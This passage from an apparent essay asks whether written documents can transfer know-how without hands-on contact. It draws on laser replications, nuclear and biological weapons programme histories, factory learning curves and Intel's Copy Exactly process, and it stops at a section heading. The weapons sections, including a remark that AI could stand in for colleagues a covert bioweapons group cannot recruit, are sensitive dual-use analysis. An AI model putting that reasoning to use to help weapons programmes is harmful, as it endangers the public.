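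A fairer test of written instructions was just beginning when Collins wrote. A journal had published an unusually detailed article on one type of TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory set out to build the laser from the article, but first telephoned the writers to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory had succeeded. The call suggests that even a very good document leaves questions open, and that a conversation can settle some of them without a visit.

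Much of the missing detail, such as "keep the top lead short" or "use silk", could have gone into print once someone noticed it. In the sapphire paper, Collins says the degree of vacuum and the length of the thread were either details nobody had mentioned or things the two groups had not thought to compare. He thinks the greasing and clamping did have to be shown, because we have no exact words for how much grease or how much care to use. But the experimenter judged the grease by eye, so a close-up film of good and bad examples might have taught much of the greasing. Collins found nothing in the case that resembled learning a language.

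He also proposed, as a modest remedy, that experimenters report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes. His invented example is a measurement that first took 17 months and about 165 runs, and now takes around seven runs for each new sample. A reader who failed ten times would then know this was normal. Scientists leave such figures out because admitting difficulty looks like weakness. The figures would be particularly useful to an AI system planning experiments, since the published record makes science look easier than it is.

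The most useful comparison for the argument about AI would be a learner with a good laboratory and all the documents but nobody to ask. Neither study includes one, because physicists who could visit or telephone a successful laboratory had little reason to work alone. The closest cases are independent discoveries. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced kind of TEA laser. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported a replication of the sapphire result that Collins calls independent, using tungsten wire instead of silk. Strong groups could therefore sometimes succeed by experiment, but they still had to do the experiments, which supports the view that missing know-how causes delay rather than a lasting barrier.

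### Replication in psychology

Scientists now publish far more detail than the laser builders did, especially in psychology, where many well-known findings failed to hold up when others repeated the experiments. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) studied 16 Dutch projects set up to repeat earlier studies, mostly in psychology. They interviewed the project leaders and about 20 other researchers, and observed the work in six of the projects.

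The replicators expected to follow a set of instructions, but many had to ask the original researchers what the instructions meant or what was missing from them. One said that the paper she was working from was well reported, but that her team could not have repeated its analysis without talking to the people who wrote it. The replicators tried to do better by putting their own protocols, materials and data online, which helped but did not remove the problem. A laboratory manager who ran several replications from such protocols still had to contact the people who had written them, and once went through a whole protocol with them on a video call.

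Other skills came only with practice. One research assistant had to be strict and cold enough to put participants under stress, and she learned this by imitating her supervisor and rehearsing. The supervisor also had trainees go through the experiment as participants so they knew how it felt. Another researcher told an assistant to practise with the eye tracker on a roommate until she had a feeling for it, and to stay calm, because a nervous experimenter makes the participant nervous too. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found such skill obviously important in every project where they watched laboratory work.

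They did not compare experimenters trained in person with others who had only the protocol, so we can't tell how much the training changed the results. Psychologists also lack the laser builders' clear test of success. When a replication failed, as often happened, the team might have missed something the original experimenters did, or the original finding might have been a fluke. Most teams tried to limit later arguments by writing down in advance what would count as success. In one project with several laboratories, the researchers agreed on the data but still argued at length about whether they had replicated the study.

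## What weapons programmes could and could not learn from documents

Physicists who wanted a TEA laser could usually telephone someone who had one, but states that wanted nuclear weapons mostly could not consult weapons designers, because the governments that employed the designers kept them from talking. Some of these states had documents, and they had more money and stronger motives than any university laboratory, so their history is better evidence than the laser case of what a capable organisation can do with documents when it has nobody to ask.

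### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, contrary to a common view. Nuclear physics textbooks will survive, but much of a designer's skill exists only in people. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, the last skilled people would die without successors. A later government that found the drawings could still make the weapons, but it would have to repeat much of the original work of invention.

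Part of their evidence was the history of the American wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a later version of the article, describes how badly the physicists underestimated the task. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought building the bomb would be easy once the material for it had been produced. The first plan allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial. But some of what the laboratory lacked in 1943 was ordinary scientific data, which could be written down once it had been measured.

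MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said these left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured energy of an explosion came within 25% of it. They used what they called judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust. One designer had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and couldn't. A physicist new to the work needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about fifty to seventy experienced designers.

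The factories relied on this judgment too. For each type of weapon, they sent one laboratory 150 to 200 queries a month about parts with a nick or scratch, and the designers had to decide whether the damage mattered. Bob Harrison used the same judgment when he ignored the thin wires on his second laser.

Many of the designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgment. MacKenzie answers that the few who supported a ban also thought judgment was necessary, as did the computing specialists, whom one might expect to defend their programs. A more serious problem is that most of these designers had worked only on advanced weapons, which were close to the limits of what would work. MacKenzie accepts that the physics of simpler weapons leaves more room for error. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about how much judgment a country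 needs for its first bomb.

### How much time the documents saved

The dates below come from MacKenzie's comparison of national programmes.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description, but no contact with designers |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
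| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on materials, but not on weapon design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on weapon design |

The Soviet Union had the best documents. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviets, gave them a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. *Notes on Dark Sun* reports that an earlier batch of spy material, from 1944, ran to about 3,000 pages, and that a physicist who joined the intelligence service's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

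The Soviet designers took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, at first asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not reduced the experimental work much, because his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Some of this work may have been checking, since the team couldn't be sure the stolen papers were accurate.

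The documents may still have saved the Soviet Union time, though nobody knows how long the bomb would have taken without Fuchs. The country was recovering from a devastating war and had to build a whole industry to produce the material for the bomb. MacKenzie concedes that nobody can separate the years spent on this from the years spent on design. The documents and the published American history also gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

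Britain had Los Alamos veterans as well as documents. The veterans wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but they often did not know how to make the parts, because none of them had been involved in all of the work. The British also changed the design because of a safety worry, so their bomb was not quite a copy of the American one. In 1944 Britain planned for a research staff of under 400, but by 1952 it employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

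The British had far more contact with experienced people than the Soviets did and still took a year longer, which counts against the view that such contact matters most. MacKenzie attributes some of the delay to Britain's smaller resources and to other parts of its government that would not release skilled staff. If that is right, money and priority can outweigh a large advantage in know-how.

The later cases are less well documented. American officials said China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that had already worked, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought specialised equipment and computer programs from abroad, yet it had no weapon after about fifteen years. MacKenzie thinks Iraq's main weakness was a shortage of skilled staff, but Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to take a harder route to a bomb.

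Access to every relevant document did not guarantee success, even within one country. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, and its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests failed, and in one of them the tower that held the device was still standing afterwards. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so we can learn little about copying from its failures. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, at least up to the mid-1990s, and MacKenzie admits that this counts against the idea that the skill is tied to one place.

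### A delay, and who benefits from it

In *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis concludes that missing know-how slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Dennis thinks the delay is useful to other governments because it gives them time to notice the programme and respond.

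Dennis uses PCR, a method for copying DNA, as an example of skill that was eventually built into equipment. When PCR was new, each laboratory tended to depend on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. But Dennis doubts that a government could buy a whole weapons industry the same way. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete production system, and Dennis asks who in Libya could have operated it.

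States that succeeded in building nuclear weapons mostly trained their own people. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that they often sent scientists to foreign laboratories, usually as part of a civilian energy programme, and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Soviet weapons scientists did not leave for hostile states in large numbers, although Western governments feared in the 1990s that they would. Iran may be an exception, since Dennis cites evidence that it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

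Carrigan also describes a gap in Iran's know-how that turned out to be small. Iranian engineers had plenty of information about a type of machine for enriching uranium, but many of their machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that the machines were failing because assembly workers were not taking a simple precaution. By then they had lost a number of machines and probably some weeks. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, and the Iranians worked it out without being told.

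Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that groups partly rebuild such knowledge each time they deal with one another. Exchanges between the American plants and laboratories fit this view. Drawings did not specify whether a scratched part was good enough, so the two sides had to decide case by case. If Sims is right, hiring one expert or obtaining one archive will bring less know-how than expected, because some of it depended on people in the other groups.

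MacKenzie and Spinardi draw a modest conclusion about uninvention. Everybody would still know that the weapons work, and a new programme could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, they add that they cannot rule out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats uninvention as a matter of degree. He thinks a disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons if it did not care about time, difficulty or cost, but that dismantling the institutions and letting the skills lapse would make this harder.

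States that keep their weapons can lose know-how by accident, as the United States did with Fogbank, a warhead material. MacKenzie expected that a permanent end to testing would have a similar effect on design know-how. One veteran remembered that during the testing pause that began in 1958, designers started to believe their calculations, especially young designers whose older colleagues had left.

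### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had meanwhile tested how far newcomers could get with public information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), in 1964 the laboratory asked three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. It had picked them because they knew nothing about the subject. The project was called "Nth Country", after the worry about which country would be the "nth" to get the bomb.

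After three years of part-time work, the physicists submitted a design. A Livermore weapons designer told them that, if built, it would have produced an explosion on the same order as Hiroshima. According to newly declassified records (National Security Archive, 2025), the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

The evidence for this verdict is incomplete. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) explains that the press accounts of success came from interviews with participants, and that the government heavily redacted the official report before releasing it. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report includes a critique of the design by two experts, but the censors removed too much of it for readers to tell how serious the objections were.

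The Nth Country Experiment does not establish *Nautilus*'s conclusion that the obstacle for a new nuclear state was getting the material, not scientific know-how. It tested whether three physicists could produce a plausible design on paper. They did not have to produce the material, manufacture the parts or make a working weapon, which *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) rightly stresses are much harder. Los Alamos already had the basic idea of the bomb in early 1943, and most of the work came afterwards.

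The physicists also had help that a real newcomer would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to experienced weapons designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. So the physicists got reliable feedback without having to do most of the tests or wonder whether they had done them badly. This removed most of the slow contact with the world on which premise 3 of the argument about AI depends. The experiment is good evidence that documents and intelligence can get someone as far as a design, and modern computers would make this easier.

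### Biological weapons programmes

Amesh Adalja, a physician who works on biosecurity, says that audiences almost always ask him why nobody has carried out a large biological attack if the weapons are so easy to make. He admits in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) that he never had a satisfying answer. He found a better one in the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compared the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

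*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, treats lack of access to specialised knowledge as the greatest barrier to developing such weapons. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so they behave unpredictably and experience matters more. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a separate study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, similarly found that money, recipes and equipment were not enough without the staff's accumulated experience.

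But the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes had skilled people and plenty of money, and they still achieved less than the two governments wanted. In the article "Barriers to Bioweapons", Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that collecting the information and the experts does not guarantee a weapon, because success also depends on how managers organise the work. The later book *Barriers to Bioweapons* describes the American programme as a case of scientific progress and operational failure, and the Soviet one as a case of failed integration. A programme can employ people with all the necessary skills and still fail if its research and production staff do not learn from each other.

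Secrecy also stops knowledge from spreading, even among a covert programme's own members, because the programme has to limit who knows what. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this held back the smaller programmes, including South Africa's and Aum's. From outside, it can look like a lack of skill, because workers who are not allowed to consult their colleagues make the same mistakes they would make if they had no one to ask.

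Bad luck is the hardest cause to isolate. The five programmes differed in size, period and purpose, so nobody can say how often a group like Aum would have failed if it had tried again. Aum made and used a chemical weapon, so it was not incompetent at everything.

How much AI could help depends on which of these causes applies. Better advice would not rescue a state programme whose departments refuse to cooperate. But an AI might replace some of the colleagues whom a small covert group could not safely recruit, which would weaken the limit that secrecy imposes even if the AI taught nobody a manual skill. Researchers have begun to test in laboratories whether AI can also help untrained people with the manual work.

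### The programmes nobody knows about

All these comparisons rely on programmes that outsiders know something about, often because the programme ended, its country lost a war or someone defected. According to an Arms Control Association review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, very little was known about the American and Soviet biological programmes between 1972 and 1989, when the first Soviet biological weapons scientist defected to Britain. An analyst who counted the known programmes in 1985 would have known little about what the Soviet Union was doing.

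The resulting bias could be in either direction. If some programmes have succeeded in secret, the known cases make the barrier look higher than it is. If many small groups have tried, failed and given up unnoticed, the known cases make it look lower. The absence of large biological attacks does not prove that the barrier is high, because few groups may have wanted to carry one out.

This affects the nuclear record less, since a nuclear test is hard to hide. Historians can be fairly confident that the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each needed between four and nine years, and that gaps in the documents did not permanently stop any of them. They have no comparable list of dates for biological weapons.

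## Learning and forgetting in production

Unlike a country building its first bomb, a factory makes the same product thousands of times and usually records the hours worked. Economists can use these records to measure how fast an organisation gains know-how and, in a few cases, how fast it loses it.

### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published figures showing that the labour cost of each aeroplane fell as a factory built more. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) reports that military planners had begun to use the same idea at least a decade earlier.

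Wright's pattern is that cost falls by about the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. (Cumulative output is everything the factory has made so far.) The share of the cost that remains after a doubling is the progress ratio, so a ratio of 80% means a 20% fall. Suppose the first unit takes c(1) hours and the progress ratio is p. After k doublings the factory has made N = 2^k units, and the latest one takes c(1)p^k hours. Since k is the base-2 logarithm of N, this is the same as

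c(N) = c(1)N^(-b), where p = 2^(-b)

The exponent b measures how steep the curve is. At an 80% ratio it is about 0.32. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64, the eighth 51 and the hundredth about 23. Halving the hours requires cumulative output to grow to more than eight times its current level, so the time per unit doesn't fall from 23 hours to 11 or 12 until about the 860th unit. The formula has the same form as the power law of practice for individuals, but here N is the cumulative output of a whole organisation.

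A 1967 review, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, points out that Wright's hypothesis was about the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, not the cost of the latest one. If the average follows an 80% curve, the first hundred aircraft take an average of 23 hours each, but the hundredth takes about 15. The average and unit curves have almost the same slope after the first few aircraft, but anyone budgeting for the hundredth needs to know which curve a figure refers to.

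Wright observed only that cost and cumulative output moved together. Thompson notes that Wright was careful not to call this a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. That name came into use later, and it makes the curve sound like direct evidence of know-how.

### Where a car plant keeps what it learns

If an organisation learns, the knowledge could be in its workers' skills and memories, in which case a newcomer would have to acquire it as an apprentice does. It could also be in the equipment, the layout of the line and the written procedures, which a newcomer could take over along with the building.

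In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed records from a major car maker's assembly plant to track defects at hundreds of separate processes along the production line. Learning was fast, and the average number of defects per car fell by roughly 70% in the first two months of production.

The plant began with one shift and added a second some weeks later. From the outset, the second shift's defect rate was about as low as the rate the first shift had reached by then. If the first shift's workers had held most of the knowledge, the second shift should have started with a high defect rate and then improved. The two shifts also tended to have trouble at the same places on the line, which suggests that the causes lay more in the equipment or job design than in the workers.

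Levitt and colleagues concluded that the plant's workers had not retained most of the knowledge, although much of it had come through them. For example, a worker notices that a part keeps going in crooked, the plant's measurement system records the defect, and somebody changes the fixture or the procedure. After that, nobody on either shift needs to know about the problem. This is Collins's fourth route, in which engineers build a skill into equipment, but at the plant it took weeks and happened in hundreds of places at once.

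The result doesn't show that a manual would have been enough. The second shift worked in the same building with the same machines, and could ask people who had been there from the start. The industry also had a century of practice at running assembly lines, and the plant had a system for finding and fixing defects. The skills needed to set up such a system may be much harder to pass on than anything the plant learned about that year's car.

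*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* treats the learning curve in chip factories as the result of deliberate efforts to raise yield (the share of chips that work) rather than a by-product of making a lot of chips. If that's right, the progress ratio isn't fixed. A better investigator could learn more from each batch and make the curve steeper, but would still need batches to study.

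### Learning from other chipmakers

A newcomer to an industry has no production experience of its own, so it matters a great deal how much it can learn from other firms' output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this for DRAM chips, which hold a computer's working data. When a new chip first goes into production, as many as 90% of the units may be useless, but the failure rate can drop below 10% with experience. A factory that raises its yield from 10% to 90% gets nine times as many good chips for the same work.

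Irwin and Klenow had quarterly shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip. They defined a firm's experience as

E = own output + α × (output of other firms in its country) + γ × (output of firms abroad)

with all output cumulative. If both α and γ are zero, firms learn only from themselves. If both are one, a chip made by a competitor on the other side of the world teaches a firm as much as one of its own.

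They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price and its market share, reasoning that a firm with a bigger share must make chips more cheaply. In their model, if buyers respond to price as earlier studies suggested, a firm with 18% of the market has a cost equal to 90% of the price, and a firm with 1.8% has a cost equal to 99%. This cost subtracts what making a chip today saves on later chips, so a firm may sensibly sell below its current production cost while it is still learning.

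Cost fell by about 20% for each doubling of experience. The estimates of α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned over three times as much from making one more chip as from another firm making one. But there were many other firms. If a firm has made 10 million chips and the rest of the world 40 million, the others' output adds as much to its experience as about 12 million chips of its own, which is more than the 10 million it has made.

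Irwin and Klenow found that firms learned about as much from firms abroad as from firms in their own country. They found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster than others, though many Americans then believed they did. Experience with one generation of chip helped little with the next, with a weak effect in only two of the seven generations. The leading firm in one generation and its competitors therefore had to do most of their learning again a few years later.

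The spillover figures are less reliable than the learning rate. Irwin and Klenow's first method gave spillover estimates too imprecise to be useful. The figures above come from a simpler method, which they say probably overstates spillovers. Knowledge might have spread when engineers changed jobs or talked to each other, or when firms set up joint ventures, but they couldn't tell which, and the data on joint ventures were too imprecise to help. An AI system could not rely on any of these channels without people or money to use them. A newcomer with no production of its own might not learn at the same rate either, since every firm in the data was already making chips and had engineers who could understand what they heard.

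### How organisations forget

On Wright's formula, a factory can only get better, because cumulative output never falls. But workers leave, suppliers close, and people stop doing the small things that nobody wrote down. Economists call the resulting loss organizational forgetting, and model it by replacing cumulative output with a stock of experience that leaks:

E(t) = λE(t-1) + q(t-1)

Here E(t) is the stock at the start of month t, q(t-1) is the number of units made the previous month, and λ is the share of the old stock that the organisation keeps from one month to the next. If λ is one, none of the stock is lost and E is cumulative output. Labour per unit now depends on E as it did on N before.

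Suppose a factory makes ten units a month and keeps 96% of its experience from each month to the next. Its experience, measured in units produced, grows until the 4% monthly loss equals the ten units added, at 250 units. The factory then stops improving while output stays at that rate. If it shuts for a year, its experience falls to 250 × 0.96^12, or about 153 units. At an 80% progress ratio, the first units after it reopens need about 17% more labour than the last ones before it closed.

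Recovery takes longer than the shutdown did. At ten units a month, the factory needs about 17 months to make up half of the lost experience, and labour per unit is then still about 7% too high. Even with a 17% penalty, the factory in this example is far better off than one starting from nothing.

Forgetting can also happen while the factory stays open. If it permanently cuts output from ten units a month to five, its stock of experience gradually falls towards 125 and labour per unit ends up 25% higher, even though cumulative output keeps rising. This can't happen under simple learning, so an organisation that cuts its output can be used to tell the two models apart.

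### Liberty ships and an airliner

During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a single standard design. Because many yards were building the same ship, economists have treated the programme as close to an experiment. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded that the yards' knowledge depreciated rapidly and that cumulative output, as a measure, greatly overstates how much of it lasts.

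They estimated that a yard kept only about 75% of its stock of knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, about 3% would be left after a year without production. If the progress ratio were 80%, the yard would then need about three times as much labour per ship as before the stoppage. The yards did not stop production for a year, so the one-year figures are extrapolated from how productivity changed as monthly output rose and fell.

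Argote and colleagues also found that yards that started later began with higher productivity than the early yards had. Once a yard was in production, though, it did not seem to gain any more from the others' experience. In the chip industry, by contrast, firms kept learning from one another. One possible reason is that the late starters got the improved plans and methods all at once, and what was left to learn was specific to each yard.

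*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used primary records from the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting than those previously reported. The earlier and later estimates describe the same shipbuilding programme, so the difference comes from the data and the methods. The earlier figure of 25% a month was always hard to believe, because it meant that a yard forgot most of what it knew within three months, while many of the same people were still building the same ship.

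The airliner is a better test because its maker did cut output sharply. Lockheed built about 250 of its L-1011, a wide-bodied jet, over about 14 years, and production slowed when sales slumped in the mid-1970s. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard found that the production records did not fit a simple learning model, which predicts that unit cost falls as cumulative output rises. A model with forgetting fitted much better. He estimated that Lockheed kept about 96% of its experience each month, or about 61% over a year, which is the rate in the example above.

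Benkard also found that only some of Lockheed's experience carried over from one version of the L-1011 to the next, so the company lost know-how when it changed the product as well as when it slowed production. Even with what it learned, Lockheed sold the aircraft for less than it cost to build for almost the whole production run.

Lockheed's losses seem at odds with the car plant, where most of the knowledge was not in the workers, but the two plants may have stored their knowledge in different places. A car plant repeats each operation many times a day, so a fixture that causes trouble is worth redesigning. An aircraft plant that completes a few airliners a month has less chance to do this, and presumably relies more on what individual mechanics remember, which it loses when it lays them off. This is a conjecture, since the two studies measured different things, but it fits the economists'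 point that firms write down or build in what they expect to use often.

### What else makes costs fall

The main objection to learning curves is that a factory changes in other ways as its cumulative output rises. It buys better machines, runs at a larger scale, and may do less careful work. All of these lower the labour per unit even if nobody learns anything.

The Liberty ships are again the best example. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used historical records unavailable to earlier researchers and looked closely at Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker rose impressively there, but this was strongly associated with growth in equipment per worker. Quality also fell. Thompson measured it by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew's lives.

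A rough calculation shows how investment could be mistaken for learning. In a common economic model, output per worker rises with equipment per worker raised to a power of about 0.3. If a yard learned nothing but doubled its equipment per worker every time its cumulative output doubled, labour per ship would fall by 19% at each doubling. Someone who ignored the equipment would report a learning curve of almost exactly 80%. Real yards did not invest on quite this schedule, but investment and cumulative output rose together, and even a weaker link would make learning look faster than it was.

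Scale also makes forgetting harder to estimate. A yard that launches ten ships a month can give each crew a single job and keep its specialised equipment in use. When orders fall, it loses those savings and labour per ship rises, as it would if the yard had forgotten something. So when costs rise after a cut in output, as Lockheed's did, researchers must estimate how much of the rise comes from running a large plant below capacity.

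Studies of learning in chip production usually use prices rather than costs, but prices can also fall because new competitors force the first producer to charge less. Irwin and Klenow traced the widely quoted figure for chips, a 28% fall for each doubling of cumulative output, through a government report to a magazine article and a Commerce Department study, which had used industry-wide prices from an electronics newsletter. Their own method allowed for shrinking profit margins and still gave an average of 20%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the industry, accounted for firms making several kinds of chip at once. It found smaller learning effects, which were strongest early in a chip's life.

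The improvement at the car plant is the hardest to attribute to anything other than learning. The data came from one plant with one set of records, and most of the improvement came within weeks, which left little time for new investment. Falling quality can't explain it either, because quality is what improved. But the finding covers the steep early part of the curve, when people are removing obvious faults, so it is weaker evidence on whether a factory goes on learning from its output for years afterwards.

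### Time or output

Even with perfect data on machines and quality, it would be hard to tell whether a factory's costs fall because it has produced more or because time has passed. Materials improve, suppliers offer better tools, and scientists publish new results regardless of how much the factory produces.

Suppose output grows at a steady rate g for a long time. Cumulative output then grows at the rate g too. Suppose also that costs fall at a steady rate m purely because of progress elsewhere. Cost then changes in proportion to e^(-mt) and cumulative output in proportion to e^(gt). Putting one in terms of the other gives

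c ∝ N^(-m/g)

which is Wright's formula with b = m/g. If output doubles every two years and costs fall by 20% every two years, the result is an 80% learning curve with no learning in it. No statistical technique can separate the two explanations with data like these, because they fit equally well.

The experience and time explanations make different predictions once growth changes. If the factory speeds up and doubles its cumulative output in six months, costs should fall by 20% in those six months if experience is responsible, but only by about 5% if time is. This is hard to test because firms don't change their output at random. They often expand because costs have fallen and they can sell more at a lower price, so the lower costs may be causing the higher output.

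To get around this, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered tanks and aircraft to win battles rather than because they had become cheap. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to a trend over time unrelated to experience.

If that split holds elsewhere, experience accounts for only about half of b. An 80% curve becomes one of about 89%, and on experience alone the hundredth unit takes 48 hours instead of 23. That is still a large saving, but an organisation that sped up production to move down the curve sooner would gain much less than the usual formula implies. The same would be true of an AI running a factory, unless it could also speed up the outside progress responsible for the other half.

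## Moving a chip-making process to a new factory

The second shift at the car plant began with a low defect rate, but it used the first shift's building and machines. A company that opens a factory elsewhere has to reproduce those too. Chipmakers do this regularly, and it is a severe test of whether know-how can move, because a small mistake at almost any step can ruin the product.

### How yields multiply

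Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the same circuit. An advanced process has many hundreds of steps, in which machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it, etch part of it away and clean the surface, over and over. If each of n steps leaves a share y of the chips good, and failures at different steps are independent, the overall yield is

Y = y^n

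If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, which would be an excellent rate in most trades, only 37% of the chips work. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% do.

A new factory can get nearly every step right and still have a low yield. Suppose it reaches 99.99% on 990 of the 1,000 steps but lacks some detail in the other ten and manages only 90% on each. Its overall yield is about 32%. Problems in real factories are harder to fix than this calculation suggests, because steps affect one another. A film that is slightly too thick may do no harm until a later step has to etch through it, so engineers may first see a fault many steps after its cause.

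Even established companies once had very low yields. Intel (1998) published typical figures compiled by Eugene Meieran, one of its senior engineers. In 1975 about 40% of wafers got through the factory, 40% of the chips on those wafers worked, and 90% of the working chips survived packaging and final testing, for an overall yield of 14%. By 1997 the three figures were 90%, 85% and 99%, for an overall yield of 76%.

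### Intel before Copy Exactly

Intel was good at inventing chips in the early 1980s but poor at making them, and Japanese companies were underselling it. In a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing then and later became its chairman, recalled taking planeloads of staff to tour Japanese factories. After about two years, they concluded that the Japanese were applying statistics and ordinary engineering discipline and expecting more from their production lines, none of which was very sophisticated or secret. Intel trained the whole company in these methods, and by 1990 Japanese executives were visiting to see how Intel did it. Much of what Intel had lacked was therefore already codified, but its engineers weren't using it on the factory floor.

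Intel still had trouble moving a new process from the development factory to the factories that would make the chips in volume. For the 1.5-micron generation (named for the size of the chip's smallest features, in thousandths of a millimetre), it relied on a small group of experts and had few rules. Engineers treated a transfer as a chance to install newer machines or improve the recipes, which are each machine's settings. The process had few enough variables that they could usually find the cause when something went wrong.

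By the one-micron generation, engineers measured each step against a target, but most projects concentrated on matching the finished devices and kept making changes along the way. The first production factory roughly matched the development line at the start, then fell behind it for a time around the end of the second year. Two more factories, already making other products, kept many of their own methods and needed months of work by special teams to catch up. In effect, each factory went through the same learning curve separately.

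With the next generation, 0.8 microns, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original yields. Performance dropped after every transfer, and Intel's staff called this the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield curve.

### What Intel copied

Intel adopted a rule it called Copy Exactly for the 0.5-micron generation. The receiving factory had to copy everything that might affect the process or the way people ran it. Engineers could depart from the original only where an exact copy was physically impossible, as with Europe's different mains voltage, or where a change offered an overwhelming competitive benefit.

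Intel said the things it copied included equipment, suppliers, plumbing, the clean room and training methods. Engineers also had to match the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Some asked whether they could use a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line if the pressure was the same. They could not, because equal pressure under good conditions did not guarantee that the two setups would behave the same way while the pressure was changing or after the equipment had aged.

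This caution arose because, as features shrank, air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water began to affect results, though engineers had once been able to ignore them. Once, the length of an electrode's cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Similarly, the top lead of the TEA laser had to be short, although no circuit diagram showed its length.

Engineers then compared the two sites at four levels, using formal statistical tests:

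1. The physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flow, temperature and electrical power.
2. The result of each step, such as the thickness and composition of a film.
3. Test structures built from several steps, such as small capacitors and long winding metal lines.
4. The finished chips.

They had to pass each level before going on to the next. If the sites differed, they had to find the cause and were not allowed to compensate for it. Suppose a film comes out too thin because gas is flowing too slowly. Running the machine for longer would restore the thickness, but the film might have a slightly different composition, and nobody would notice until chips began to fail.

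Intel also had to keep the process the same at both sites, so it began controlling changes before the transfer started. Engineers at either site could still propose improvements, but once a joint board approved one, both sites normally had to adopt it within a week. Suppliers had to introduce their own improvements on the development line first. The new factory treated the first machine of each type as a change, and engineers recorded how it differed from the original, what might go wrong and how they would correct it. Staff from both sites inspected both lines and worked from shared documents rather than local versions.

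### Whether it worked

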